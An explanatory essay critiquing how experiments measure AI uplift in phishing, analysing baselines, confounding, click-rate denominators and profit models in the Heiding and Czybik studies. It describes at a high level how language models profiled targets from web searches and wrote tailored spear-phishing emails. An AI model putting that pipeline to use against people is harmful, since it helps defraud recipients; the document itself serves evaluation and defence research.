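# How Study Design Distorts Measurements of AI Phishing and Persuasion

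## What do these studies measure, and what is uplift?

In phishing, an attacker poses as a bank, an employer or a colleague, usually in an email, and tries to get the recipient to reveal a password, open a harmful file or send money. It is a form of social engineering, which means deceiving or manipulating people into acting against their own interests. Microsoft (2025) traced 28% of the breaches its incident responders investigated to phishing or other social engineering, compared with 18% to unpatched web systems and 12% to exposed remote-access services.

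In generic phishing an attacker sends the same message to many people, while in spear phishing the attacker uses information about a person or small group to tailor the message to them. The difference is one of degree, and *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels: messages with little or no personalisation, messages that reflect where someone works or studies, and messages that draw on a person's current projects, interests and collaborators. That last kind of tailoring used to take a person's time. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do both the research and the writing for very little money, and since 2023 researchers have run experiments to measure how much this helps an attacker.

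### The usual experiment, and where it stops

In most of these experiments, researchers recruit volunteers, or select staff at an organisation that has agreed to take part, and assign them to groups, called arms, that receive different kinds of message. One arm might get ordinary spam, another an email written by a human specialist, and a third an email written by an AI. Each email contains a link unique to its recipient, so a server can log who clicked it. The researchers then compare click rates across the arms. Heiding and colleagues used this design with 101 people in four arms, and their link led to a survey.

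A real attack has to get through more steps than that. A mail filter must let the message through, the recipient must open it, click, and type a password or approve a payment, and the attacker must then turn the password into access or money. The chance of harm is a product:

chance of harm = chance of delivery × chance of opening, once delivered × chance of a click, once opened × chance of entering credentials, once clicked × chance of loss, once entered

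Most studies record nothing after the click, because clicks are harmless to record and an ethics board would not approve an experiment that went on to steal people's money. But the ratio of clicks between two arms equals the ratio of harm only if people who click are equally likely to complete the later steps in both arms, and they may not be. Suppose 50 people click on an AI's email and 20 click on a piece of spam. If one in five of those who clicked on the AI's email then types a password, and one in two of those who clicked on the spam does, each campaign collects ten passwords. This could happen because crude spam may attract clicks only from very gullible people.

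The last step, from stolen password to loss, can also fail. Microsoft says multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, blocks over 99% of unauthorised access attempts. That figure is weak evidence about phishing, because more than 97% of the identity attacks in Microsoft's data are attempts to guess passwords, and some phishing operations are designed to get around the second factor. Few experiments measure either password theft or the losses that follow.

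The early steps also affect the click rate, because researchers have to choose whether to divide clicks by messages sent or by messages delivered. If filters stop half of 1,000 spam emails and 20 people click, the click rate is 2% of messages sent and 4% of messages delivered. If 1,000 AI emails are all delivered and 50 people click, the rate is 5% by either measure. That is 2.5 times the spam rate for messages sent and 1.25 times the spam rate for messages delivered.

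### The arithmetic of uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the best alternative otherwise available. Several different numbers can accurately describe the same result. In an invented example, 1,000 AI emails and 1,000 generic spam emails are all delivered. The AI emails get 50 clicks (5%) and the spam gets 20 (2%). The difference is 3 percentage points, and the ratio is 2.5. A press release could call the AI "150% better", and a sceptic could answer that 95% of people ignored the AI's email and 98% ignored the spam.

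The numbers also depend on the baseline, which is the message, author or method the AI is compared with. In the table, they change even though the AI gets 50 clicks in every case.

| Baseline | Clicks per 1,000 | Difference (points) | Ratio | As a headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic spam | 20 | +3.0 | 2.50 | 150% better |
| Template with the recipient's name and employer | 35 | +1.5 | 1.43 | 43% better |
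| Email by a skilled person | 45 | +0.5 | 1.11 | 11% better |
| Email by a team of specialists | 60 | −1.0 | 0.83 | 17% worse |

The row that gives the uplift depends on the attacker. Someone who writes the victim's language badly and cannot pay a better writer may have no better alternative to AI than spam or a template. An intelligence service with its own specialists would do worse by using the AI in this example.

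Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio as the main measure, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. They argue that because the ratio has no units, it allows comparison across tasks. This is doubtful for click rates, which cannot exceed 100%, so the highest possible ratio falls as the baseline rises. Their example of the smallest effect that should cause concern is a ratio of 5, which no AI could reach against a human-written email that more than 20% of recipients click on. The ratio is also infinite when the baseline is zero. They treat that as a sign of a new capability, which makes sense for a novice who could never have made a pathogen unaided, but in a small phishing study a zero baseline can be luck. If spam has a true click rate of 2% and 25 people receive it, the chance that nobody clicks is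 about 60%.

Even converting a ratio to a percentage increase can go wrong. Heiding and colleagues reported click-through rates of 12% for their control email and 54% for their AI emails, which is a ratio of 4.5 and therefore an increase of 350%. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) reports "a 450% increase in click-through rates", which looks like the ratio written as a percentage.

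### Three questions under one headline

Such figures raise three separate questions: whether AI beats ordinary spam, whether it matches a skilled human, and whether it lets an attacker do more for the same money. In the table, AI beats spam and roughly matches a skilled human, but there is no data on cost.

Click rates alone don't show which emails are the best buy for an attacker, so this example adds prices, which are also invented. A tailored email costs 10 cents from the AI and $5 in working time from the skilled person, and a spam email costs a tenth of a cent. With $500, the attacker can send 5,000 AI emails and expect 250 clicks, or send 100 handwritten ones and expect four or five. The AI barely beats the person on click rate but gets more than fifty times as many clicks per dollar. The same $500 also buys 500,000 spam emails and an expected 10,000 clicks, so spam is the best buy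 unless filters catch most of it, its clicks are worth less, or the attacker wants to get into one particular company.

In their abstract, Heiding and colleagues answer each question: the AI emails performed 350% better than the control group and as well as human experts' emails, and AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. These claims are compatible, but later coverage blurred the distinctions between them. A Microsoft summary compared the AI emails' 54% click rate with 12% for "standard attempts". The headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* then called those standard attempts "human ones", although the human experts in the experiment had done as well as the AI.

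### A disputed word

Specialists do not agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard of 33 guidelines, compares how four organisations use the word. RAND, an American research institute, uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK government's AI safety institute uses it for the help that AI might give bad actors with harmful tasks. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses it in a similar sense, mainly about weapons of mass destruction, but does not define a method. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means one model's improvement over an earlier one, with no human performance involved.

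The way studies report results varies just as much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One reports a ratio of 2.53, another reports a significance test with no significant result, and a classroom exercise only describes what chatbots told people, so these results can't be averaged.

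*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people with experience of such studies, keeps the term "human uplift study" because it has caught on, but calls it a misnomer because access to AI does not always improve performance. *Principles and Guidelines* prefers "treatment effect" to "uplift", since a treatment effect can be positive, negative or zero. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says the meaning of uplift should follow from an explicit model of the risk. For phishing, that is probably the most useful advice of the three, because it requires researchers to say who the attacker is and what that attacker would do without AI, which together determine the row of the table that applies.

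In the studies that Paskov and colleagues discuss, the participants use the AI, and the researchers measure how well they perform with and without it. In a phishing experiment, the participants are the targets, and the attacker, whose performance AI is supposed to improve, is usually one of the researchers. Comparing click rates therefore provides evidence about the messages, but it provides evidence about uplift only if we also assume what the attacker would have sent without AI.

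Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a design that would narrow the gap, with at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, AI alone, and people with AI. If these got 45, 50 and 54 clicks per 1,000, the uplift ratio would be 54/45, or 1.2. The gain from combining people and AI, relative to the better of the two alone, would be 54/50, or 1.08. Most of the attacker's benefit would then come from the model, and a human helper would add little.

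### Four ways a study can fail

Social scientists sort the weaknesses of experiments under four kinds of validity, and *Principles and Guidelines* adopts the same scheme.

Internal validity concerns whether the AI, and nothing else, caused the difference between the arms. If the AI's emails go out on Tuesday morning and the human's on Friday afternoon, the timing may explain the difference in clicks. This is called confounding, which occurs when the arms differ in some way besides the one under study and that difference could explain the result. Randomly assigning people to the arms does not fix this problem, because the flaw is in how the researchers sent the emails.

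A study has external validity if its result holds for other people, places and times. Students who signed up for a study and expect emails from it may click more readily than accountants whose employer trains them to spot phishing every quarter. Ecological validity is the part of external validity that concerns how closely a study's conditions resemble those of real attacks.

Construct validity is how well a measurement represents what a study is meant to learn about. In a study that measures clicks, someone who follows a link out of curiosity, sees a strange login page and closes it counts as a success for the attacker, even though they lost nothing.

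Statistical validity depends on whether the data support the conclusion. In the invented example, the AI's emails got 50 clicks and the skilled person's got 45. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, meaning the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1.4 percentage points in the human's favour to 2.4 in the AI's, so a thousand emails per arm are too few to show which was better. The AI's emails also got 2.5 times as many clicks as spam. The data are enough to show that the AI did better than spam, but the true ratio could reasonably be anything from 1.5 to 4.2.

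Strength in one of these kinds of validity does not make up for weakness in another. Even a flawless randomised trial does not show that people were deceived if they clicked out of curiosity. Paskov and colleagues leave statistical validity out of their scheme because their interviewees described other difficulties. Phishing research can hardly leave it out, since an experiment may have only about 25 people in each arm.

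### Who uses the numbers

Regulators are one audience for uplift studies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists human uplift studies among the evaluations that model providers can use under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives particular attention to four risks, including harmful manipulation and offensive cyber capability, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Paskov and colleagues note that laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Developers also include uplift in their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company whose threshold for offensive cyber operations is "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools. Applying that threshold requires someone to choose and test the baseline.

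Security companies use the figures to advise customers on where to spend. Microsoft's 2025 report on digital threats repeats the claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, and cites the experiment with 101 participants as the source.

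## Compared with which message?

The 50-fold profit figure comes from the second of two experiments led by Fredrik Heiding, a researcher at Harvard. In each, he and his colleagues sent people emails written by an AI, emails written by human specialists and an ordinary scam email, and compared the click rates. The specialists did much better than the AI in 2023, but the AI matched them in 2024. Both results depend heavily on which emails the researchers compared with the AI's.

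### 2023: a Starbucks gift card

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, recruited 112 people in and around a university and asked about their hobbies, newsletters and favourite brands. The answers had little in common and the researchers wanted one offer for everyone, so every email promised something from Starbucks.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four arms of about 28 people each. The control arm received an existing scam email aimed at Starbucks customers. The second arm received an email that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote from a one-sentence request. The third received an email that the researchers wrote themselves, following a set of rules called the V-Triad. The fourth received another GPT-4 email, for which the researchers revised their request until the result met the same rules.

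Arun Vishwanath, one of the researchers, based the V-Triad on real phishing emails. The triad has three parts: credibility (whether the message looks genuine), compatibility (whether it makes sense for the recipient to get it) and customizability (whether it works as the recipient expects such a message to).

| Click rate | Without the V-Triad | With the V-Triad |
|---|---|---|
| Without GPT-4 | 19–28% | 69–79% |
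| With GPT-4 | 30–44% | 43–81% |

Each result is a range because the researchers calculated it in two ways. The lower figure is the share of everyone sent the email who clicked. Only 77 of the 112 participants answered the follow-up email and claimed their reward, and the higher figure excludes those who neither clicked nor answered, on the theory that they seldom check their email. Dividing the lower figure by the higher shows that this exclusion left about 68% of the control and GPT-4 arms, 87% of the V-Triad arm, and only 53% of the combined arm.

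Excluding inactive people changes how the combined emails rank. With everyone counted, their click rate was 26 percentage points lower than that of the V-Triad emails. Without the inactive people, it was 2 points higher. The researchers concluded that the combination worked almost as well as the V-Triad alone, or better, but only the figures that exclude inactive people support that. The figures that count everyone are safer, because the exclusion removes people who read the email, distrusted it and then ignored the follow-up, but never removes anyone who clicked. It can therefore only raise a click rate, and it raises it most in the arm that loses the most people.

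Later summaries left out the ranges. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024), a Harvard Business Review article, gives only the midpoints, which are 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the V-Triad and 62% for the two combined. It also says that 60% of participants fell victim to "AI-automated" phishing. The only figure near 60% is the 62% for the combination, which the same article calls semi-automated because human experts edited the emails.

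The 2023 preprint describes its design as factorial, meaning that it tests every combination of using or not using GPT-4 and the V-Triad rules. Counting everyone, the V-Triad had the larger effect overall. It raised the click rate by 50 percentage points without GPT-4 and by 13 points with it. GPT-4 raised the click rate by 11 points without the V-Triad and lowered it by 26 points with it.

Even so, the experiment did not cleanly test who writes better. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version, reports that the researchers added a logo to the V-Triad and combined emails and made sure that both named the university. GPT-4's own email did not name it. A logo helps an email regardless of who wrote the text. The experiment also did not test individual tailoring, because everyone in an arm got the same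 email apart from details such as the name in the greeting.

### 2024: the writer and the tailoring change together

The following year, Heiding and colleagues ran a new comparison with 101 participants, again recruited through universities with a promise of "targeted marketing emails". This time the AI researched the recipients individually and wrote a separate message for each one. The table gives click rates as shares of messages sent, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

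| Arm | Writer | Tailored to | Offer | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Unknown spammer, edited by the researchers | Researchers in general | A workshop costing $320 | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Human expert | The researchers | Students and researchers at a university | A post as a research assistant | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| AI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The individual | Typically a collaboration in the recipient's field | 14 of 26 (54%) |
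| AI with human help | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, edited by the researchers | The individual | As above | 14 of 25 (56%) |

For the control email, the researchers took spam from their own inboxes and replaced its links with one to their survey. Some mail programs blocked it, so they toned down the wording until every program they tested let it through. The final version began "Dear Researcher" and advertised an eight-week course. It also seems to have been out of date. The course was to start on 1 February 2024, but the published examples of the expert and AI emails give application deadlines in mid-November 2024. If all the emails went out in the same weeks, the control email advertised a course that had started nine months earlier.

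The human experts were the researchers themselves. They wrote one email, inviting students from any discipline to join a research project, and sent it to everyone in the arm. That put it in the middle of the study's three levels of personalisation.

The AI's emails were at the highest level. A tool built on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, searched the web for each recipient, usually stopping after two to five sources, and wrote a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then used the profile to write an email. In the published example, the email praises the recipient's recent paper and proposes a project on the same subject. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. In the arm with human help, the researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails, mostly by a word or two, and corrected 8% of the profiles.

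The human experts wrote for a group while the AI wrote for individuals, so the comparison confounds the writer with the tailoring. Any difference between the expert and AI arms, or the lack of one, could come from the writer, the tailoring, or opposing effects of the two.

### "350% better"

The AI beat the control email's click rate by 350%, but so did the expert email, which involved no AI. A competent person could therefore achieve the same increase with a single template. One obvious possible explanation is the offer, since the control asked for $320 and the other emails offered a position or a collaboration.

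The 350% figure may understate the AI's lead over real spam. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues expected fewer than 5% of the control group to click, according to the journal version of their study, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (February 2026). If 5% had clicked, the AI's click rate would have been almost 11 times the control's instead of 4.5 times. The control email was edited to get past spam filters, which may also have made it more convincing than the spam it came from.

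The journal version also reports that filters blocked several other candidates for the control email, which the researchers then dropped, but never blocked an AI email. Dropping them was reasonable in a study of how people respond to phishing. But an attacker gains nothing from blocked messages, so the AI's lead over unedited spam would probably be larger if measured per message sent. The 350% is a lead over one edited advertisement for a workshop, so it is a poor estimate of the AI's lead over spam and could be too high or too low.

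### "On par with human experts"

This claim compares 26 individually researched emails with one email that 24 people received. The comparison shows that the AI system matched a good template among university people, but not that it matched experts at spear phishing in the usual sense, because the experts did not tailor their email to individuals.

The researchers could have tested tailored emails written by hand, but no arm of the experiment received them. Two of the researchers compiled profiles and wrote such emails for four targets to measure how much time the AI saves. This took them about 34 minutes per target, including 23 on research and 10 on writing.

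A mistake in the expert arm makes the tie harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 emails, the link was meant to cover four words but also covered the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. If the faulty emails are excluded, the AI's 54% looks like a lead over the experts' 38%. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the large link may have caught people's attention, or that an obvious slip may have made the sender seem more human, but they add that the difference may be chance. With groups this small it may well be, and the confidence intervals around the main results are also wide.

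Some evidence suggests that tailoring helped. When the researchers asked participants what had made the email seem trustworthy, about 40% of those who answered in the AI arms mentioned personalisation, compared with about 20% in the expert arm and none in the control arm. If tailoring did win clicks for the AI, the expert email must have made up for the lack of it in some other way, perhaps through better writing or a more attractive offer. An expert who also tailored the email might then have beaten the AI. But people's explanations of their own clicks are weak evidence, and the researchers categorised the answers together, without checking whether independent readers would have agreed.

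### "A significant improvement" since last year

Counting all participants, the click rate for emails that the AI wrote without human help rose from 30% in 2023 to 54% in 2024, while the rate for human experts fell from 69% to 54%. The expert rate probably fell because the experiments differed, not because experts became worse at phishing. The 2023 emails offered a gift card from a famous brand, while the 2024 emails offered research work to a different set of people. In 2023, people who had not clicked after three days also got the email again, a step not described in the account of the 2024 campaign. If such differences can move the expert rate by 15 points, they can also account for part of the AI's 24-point gain.

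The AI also had much more to work with in 2024. GPT-4 wrote from one sentence in 2023, while Claude had a profile of each recipient and more than 2,000 characters of instructions, which the researchers had refined through extensive testing and which included advice from the V-Triad. The closest match from 2023 is therefore the combined arm, which used both GPT-4 and the V-Triad. That arm got between 43% and 81%, a range that includes Claude's 54%. The human work per email did fall. In 2023 people reworked the request until they were satisfied with the email, while in 2024 they wrote the instructions once and the system did the rest.

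Heiding and colleagues also measured progress by scoring how much editing the AI's emails needed. By their judgment, 71% needed none in 2024, compared with 25% in 2023. The 2023 scores split 25%, 50% and 25%, as they would with four emails, and the 2023 preprint includes exactly four by GPT-4, so the 25% is probably one email. Their discussion also compares the 88% of profiles that were accurate in 2024 with this 25%, although the profiles are research on the recipient and the 25% is a score for the writing.

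Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a better model than GPT-4, and a system that finds the right person and writes a usable email without human help is an advance. But these two experiments cannot show how many of the extra clicks came from the better model.

### The case from cost and scale

The researchers gave the experts a template because someone who wants to defraud thousands of people will not spend half an hour on each. The realistic alternative to AI-tailored emails is therefore a template written by a person. They also expect a template to work less well as the audience grows more varied. An invitation to join an interdisciplinary project suits a group of only students and researchers, but would probably fail among a company's staff. The AI can write to each employee about their own work for about four cents an email. In the Harvard Business Review, Heiding and colleagues estimate that automating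 the whole process cuts its cost by more than 95%.

As an account of what an attacker would do without AI, this is a sound choice of baseline. It also changes what the result means. Among these participants, switching from the expert template to the AI brought no extra clicks. The advantage lies in what would happen with larger and more varied groups, which the experiment did not include. For that the researchers rely on a model of profit:

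profit per hour = (payoff × click rate × conversion rate − fixed cost) ÷ hours per email − hourly wage

The payoff is $136 per successful fraud, an industry estimate. The fixed cost is one cent per email for internet domains, plus four cents for the AI. The wage is what the attacker could earn in a job, $34.55 an hour in the United States or $2.25 as a world average.

The researchers found no credible figure for phishing's conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in a payment. They instead used a marketing figure of 2.35%, the median for legitimate industries, with 0.6% (real estate) and 7.9% (food and drink) as the extremes. They point out that AI remains more profitable across this range. That holds if every arm has the same conversion rate, but nobody has measured whether they do.

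At 2.35%, an AI email brings in an expected $1.72 and an expert email $1.73, so the AI's higher profit comes entirely from taking less time. In the model, each AI email takes one minute and each expert email takes 30, as if the expert wrote a new one for every recipient. In the experiment, the expert wrote one email for 24 people. The control email was also a template, but the model counts 15 minutes for each one sent. The last column of this table divides each template's writing time among the people who received it.

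| Arm | Expected revenue per email | Minutes charged per email | Profit per hour, as published | Profit per hour, writing time shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | $0.37 | 15 | −$33.1 | $2.8 |
| Human expert | $1.73 | 30 | −$31.1 | $48.1 |
| AI | $1.72 | 1 | $65.7 | $65.7 |

When the time is divided among the recipients, the expert template goes from a heavy loss to nearly three-quarters of the AI's profit. With 30 recipients instead of 24, it would be more profitable than the AI if the click rate stayed the same. Heiding and colleagues had divided time this way before, in the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, where they spread the 15 minutes for a generic email over all 112 recipients.

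The correction may be unfair to the AI, because the researchers say the fully automated process takes no human time per email. But sending a finished template takes almost none either. If we leave out time, each template email earns about five cents more than each AI email, because it has no AI costs. The template takes half an hour to write, while the researchers value building their AI system at $16,120.

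The "up to 50 times" figure is also fragile because a ratio of two profits becomes very large when the smaller one is close to zero, and has no meaning when the smaller one is a loss. At the highest conversion rate and the lower wage, the hourly profit in the preprint is $338.6 for the AI and $6.1 for the expert, a ratio of 55. The journal version lowers that wage from a Russian average of $5.47 to the world average, and the ratio falls to 36. At the middle conversion rate, the ratio in the journal version is about 80, whereas the expert lost money in the preprint.

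The cost argument does establish that tailoring by hand rarely pays in mass fraud. At the American wage, 34 minutes of work costs about $19, while the model's expected revenue would be only $3.20 per email even if every recipient clicked. At the world-average wage, the same work costs about $1.26 and pays if more than roughly 40% of recipients click. An AI that tailors for a few cents makes possible a kind of attack that most fraudsters could not afford. The researchers estimate that it needs 9,878 targets at the middle conversion rate to recover the cost of building the system. Whether it would then beat a handful of templates, each written for one profession or company, depends on how quickly a template's click rate falls as its audience widens. The model assumes a rate of decline that neither experiment measured.

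### Crossing the writer with the tailoring

An experiment can separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of tailoring with four arms: a generic email by a person, a generic email by an AI, tailored emails by a person and tailored emails by an AI. Here "generic" can include a template for a broad group, like the expert email in the 2024 study. That study tested only two of the four arms, which is too few to separate the effects, as the next table shows. The table's two middle columns contain invented results for the missing arms, and every row fits the observed result.

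| What might be true | Human, generic (observed) | AI, generic | Human, tailored | AI, tailored (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring adds 20 points, AI writing costs 20 | 54% | 34% | 74% | 54% |
| Neither matters | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| AI writing adds 10 points, tailoring costs 10 | 54% | 64% | 44% | 54% |

These possibilities call for different responses. In the top row, the danger comes from what people reveal about themselves online, and the worst attacker would be a skilled writer who uses AI to research targets. In the bottom row, researching targets doesn't help, and the danger is a well-written message that anyone can send to large numbers of people.

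When a study tests all four combinations of writer and tailoring, the effect of the writer is the AI-minus-human difference, averaged across generic and tailored emails. The effect of tailoring is the tailored-minus-generic difference, averaged across AI and human writers. Comparing the two differences behind either average shows whether tailoring helps AI writers more than human ones. Every participant counts towards both effects, so this design uses participants more efficiently than a separate experiment for each effect.

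A fair comparison needs the same kind of offer, layout and sending times in all four arms. The human and the AI should also work from the same profiles. Otherwise, a difference between the tailored arms could come from the research rather than the writing. Sharing the profiles also makes the missing human arm quick to add. At the ten minutes per email that Heiding's team measured, writing tailored emails for 25 people would take a little over four hours.

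## Were the groups alike?

One large experiment did include all four combinations of writer (AI or human) and email type (tailored or generic). In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent one phishing email to each of 7,741 staff addresses at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They report that spear phishing by AI "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing, and that the click rate for tailored emails was 2.74 times the rate for generic ones. Much of that ratio comes from differences between the people who received each type. Among people who could have received either type, the click rate per delivered email for AI-written tailored emails was about 1.5 times the rate for AI-written generic emails and 2.1 times the rate for human-written generic emails.

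### Who got which email

The researchers collected email addresses from the web, as an attacker would, and searched for information about each owner. They found some for 4,010 people and none for the other 3,731. Tailoring an email requires such information, so they sent generic phishing to all 3,731, randomly splitting them between an email written by a person and one written by an AI.

Most of the 4,010 got tailored emails. The researchers picked 100 at random to get emails written by a senior researcher, who had seven minutes per target. They split the rest into three subgroups of about 1,300 by the length of each person's AI-written profile, then picked 200 people at random from each subgroup as controls. The controls got the same two generic emails as the people without public information. The remaining 3,310 got emails tailored by small language models running on the researchers' own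 hardware.

The AI's tailored emails were mostly academic, such as conference invitations and proposals to collaborate. The human generic email was a password-reset notice, adapted from one the university had used in staff training. The AI generic email invited people to a survey about internal communication. The university set its spam filter to let through mail from the sending server, and it had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming.

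| Arm | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Published click rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, tailored | 3,310 | 3,177 (96%) | 330 | 10.0% | Emails sent |
| Human, tailored | 100 | 99 (99%) | 24 | 24.2% | Emails delivered |
| AI, generic | 2,165 | 1,735 (80%) | 65 | 3.7% | Emails delivered |
| Human, generic | 2,166 | 1,918 (89%) | 79 | 4.1% | Emails delivered |

### Where 2.74 comes from

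The ratio of 2.74 comes from two totals in an appendix. Tailored emails got 354 clicks from 3,276 deliveries (10.8%), and generic emails got 144 from 3,653 (3.9%). The tailored total includes 24 clicks on emails that a person wrote, so the ratio does not reflect AI alone. Excluding those emails lowers it only to 2.64.

The recipients matter much more. About 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without public information, and none of the tailored emails did. The university's mail system accepted 83% of the emails to these people, compared with 95% of the emails to people with public information, which suggests that many accounts in the first group were dead. Others may have accepted mail that nobody read. Even among delivered emails, the same two generic messages got clicks from 3.6% of the people without public information and 5.9% of the people with it.

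If the AI's tailoring had made no difference, its emails would have scored 5.9%, the same as generic ones sent to the same people. They would still have looked about 50% better than the generic arms as a whole, which scored 3.9%.

Czybik and colleagues report that the differences between the AI's tailored emails and each generic arm are highly significant, with a p-value below 0.00001. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the arms were really equal. A value this small all but rules out chance, but the gap could still come from confounding, meaning differences between the groups of recipients. Collecting more data in the same way would not remove that problem.

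The control subgroups allow a better comparison. Czybik's team added them to check for this bias and published the counts needed to redo the calculation. The table starts from the published ratio and changes one thing at a time. All rates are shares of emails delivered.

| Comparison | Tailored | Generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 354 of 3,276 (10.8%) | 144 of 3,653 (3.9%) | 2.74 |
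| Without the human's tailored emails | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 144 of 3,653 (3.9%) | 2.64 |
| Only people with public information | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.78 |
| The same, AI generic email only | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 1.52 |
| The same, human generic email only | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 2.10 |

Restricting the comparison to people with public information lowers the figure the most, to 1.78. Yet the paper uses the controls mainly to look for differences between the three subgroups, and its section on cost still says an attacker can gain 2.74 "for users with public information". The version in the conference proceedings also gives 2.74.

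*AI Goes Phishing*, the announcement by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, adds two more ratios. Its summary calls AI-generated phishing emails "three times as effective as generic ones", while its text gives a factor of 2.4. Dividing 10.0% by 4.1% gives 2.4, but this compares a share of emails sent with a share of emails delivered, and it does not account for the difference in recipients. In the paper, 2.4 is the lead of the human's tailored emails over the AI's.

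A comparison over time has a similar weakness. In two exercises in 2024, recipients clicked in 5.3% of the password-reset emails delivered to the university's scientific staff and 7.0% of those delivered to its other staff. The later human generic email, which was similar, got 4.1%. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff have become better at spotting such emails, though they also mention holidays and inactive accounts. The email got 4.9% among people with public information, so part of the apparent improvement may come from who was on the address list.

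### What remains among comparable people

Once everyone else is excluded, the experiment gives results for all four cells of the table, two of which Heiding's 2024 study left empty. The figures are again shares of emails delivered.

| Writer | Generic | Tailored | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9% | 24.2% | 19.3 points |
| AI | 6.8% | 10.4% | 3.6 points |

Tailoring added about 11 points, averaged over the two writers. AI authorship subtracted about 6 points, averaged over the two kinds of email, but the AI did slightly better than the human with a generic email and much worse with tailored ones. The recipients in the two tailored arms were comparable, because the researchers drew the human's 100 targets at random from everyone with public information.

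The AI's 3.6-point gain is less certain. A standard test that pools the two arms to estimate chance variation gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.52 runs from just under 1 to about 2.4, so it includes 1, which would mean no effect. The evidence for a gain over the human generic email is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.003 and an interval from 1.2 to 3.5.

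Even with similar recipients, these ratios do not isolate the effect of tailoring, because the emails differed in other ways. The generic emails asked people to reset a password or fill in a survey, while the tailored ones offered invitations suited to a career in research. The two kinds of email also had different senders, and GPT-4o wrote the generic AI email while a smaller model wrote the tailored ones.

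For someone attacking the whole university, the uplift would be smaller still, because the AI could tailor emails to only about half of the addresses. Based on the click rates per email sent, sending the AI's generic email to all 7,741 addresses would bring about 335 clicks. Sending tailored emails to the 4,010 people with public information, and the generic one to everyone else, would bring about 494, or 1.5 times as many. With the human generic email instead of the AI's, the ratio would be about 1.7.

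### Sent or delivered

Czybik and colleagues write that they measure clicks against delivered emails, but their 10.0% click rate for the AI is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent. The rate for delivered emails should be close to 10.4%, the average of the rates for the three subgroups (12.7%, 12.1% and 6.3%), which are almost equal in size. The error may have arisen because one table lists 3,310 as the number delivered. The appendix has the same error for the controls. Its caption describes their overall rates of 6.0% and 4.7% as shares of emails delivered, but they are shares of emails sent.

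The difference looks trivial, but it decides whether the AI's gain over its own generic email counts as statistically significant:

| Click rate as a share of | AI, tailored | AI, generic | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails delivered | 10.4% | 6.8% | 1.52 | 0.06 |
| Emails sent | 10.0% | 6.0% | 1.66 | 0.03 |

A researcher who chose the denominator after seeing both rows could report whichever result they preferred.

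The argument for counting every email sent is that random assignment makes groups alike only as long as everybody stays in them. Analysts call this approach intention-to-treat, which *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) defines as including all participants as originally assigned, whether or not they used the tool under study. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) warn that researchers often distort their estimates by adjusting for, or selecting on, something the treatment could have changed. Delivery is a possible example, because it happens after assignment. Another is failure to answer a follow-up email, which Heiding's team used in 2023 to exclude inactive people.

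Dropping undelivered emails would be harmless if dead accounts were the only reason for failure, because a random split would spread them evenly across the arms. The researchers randomly divided the people without public information between the two generic emails. The human's email reached 87.6% of its addresses and the AI's reached 78.9%. With more than 1,800 people in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Something about the emails, or about how and when they went out, must have affected delivery. Among people with public information, the AI's generic email also reached a smaller share of addresses (88%) than its tailored emails did (96%).

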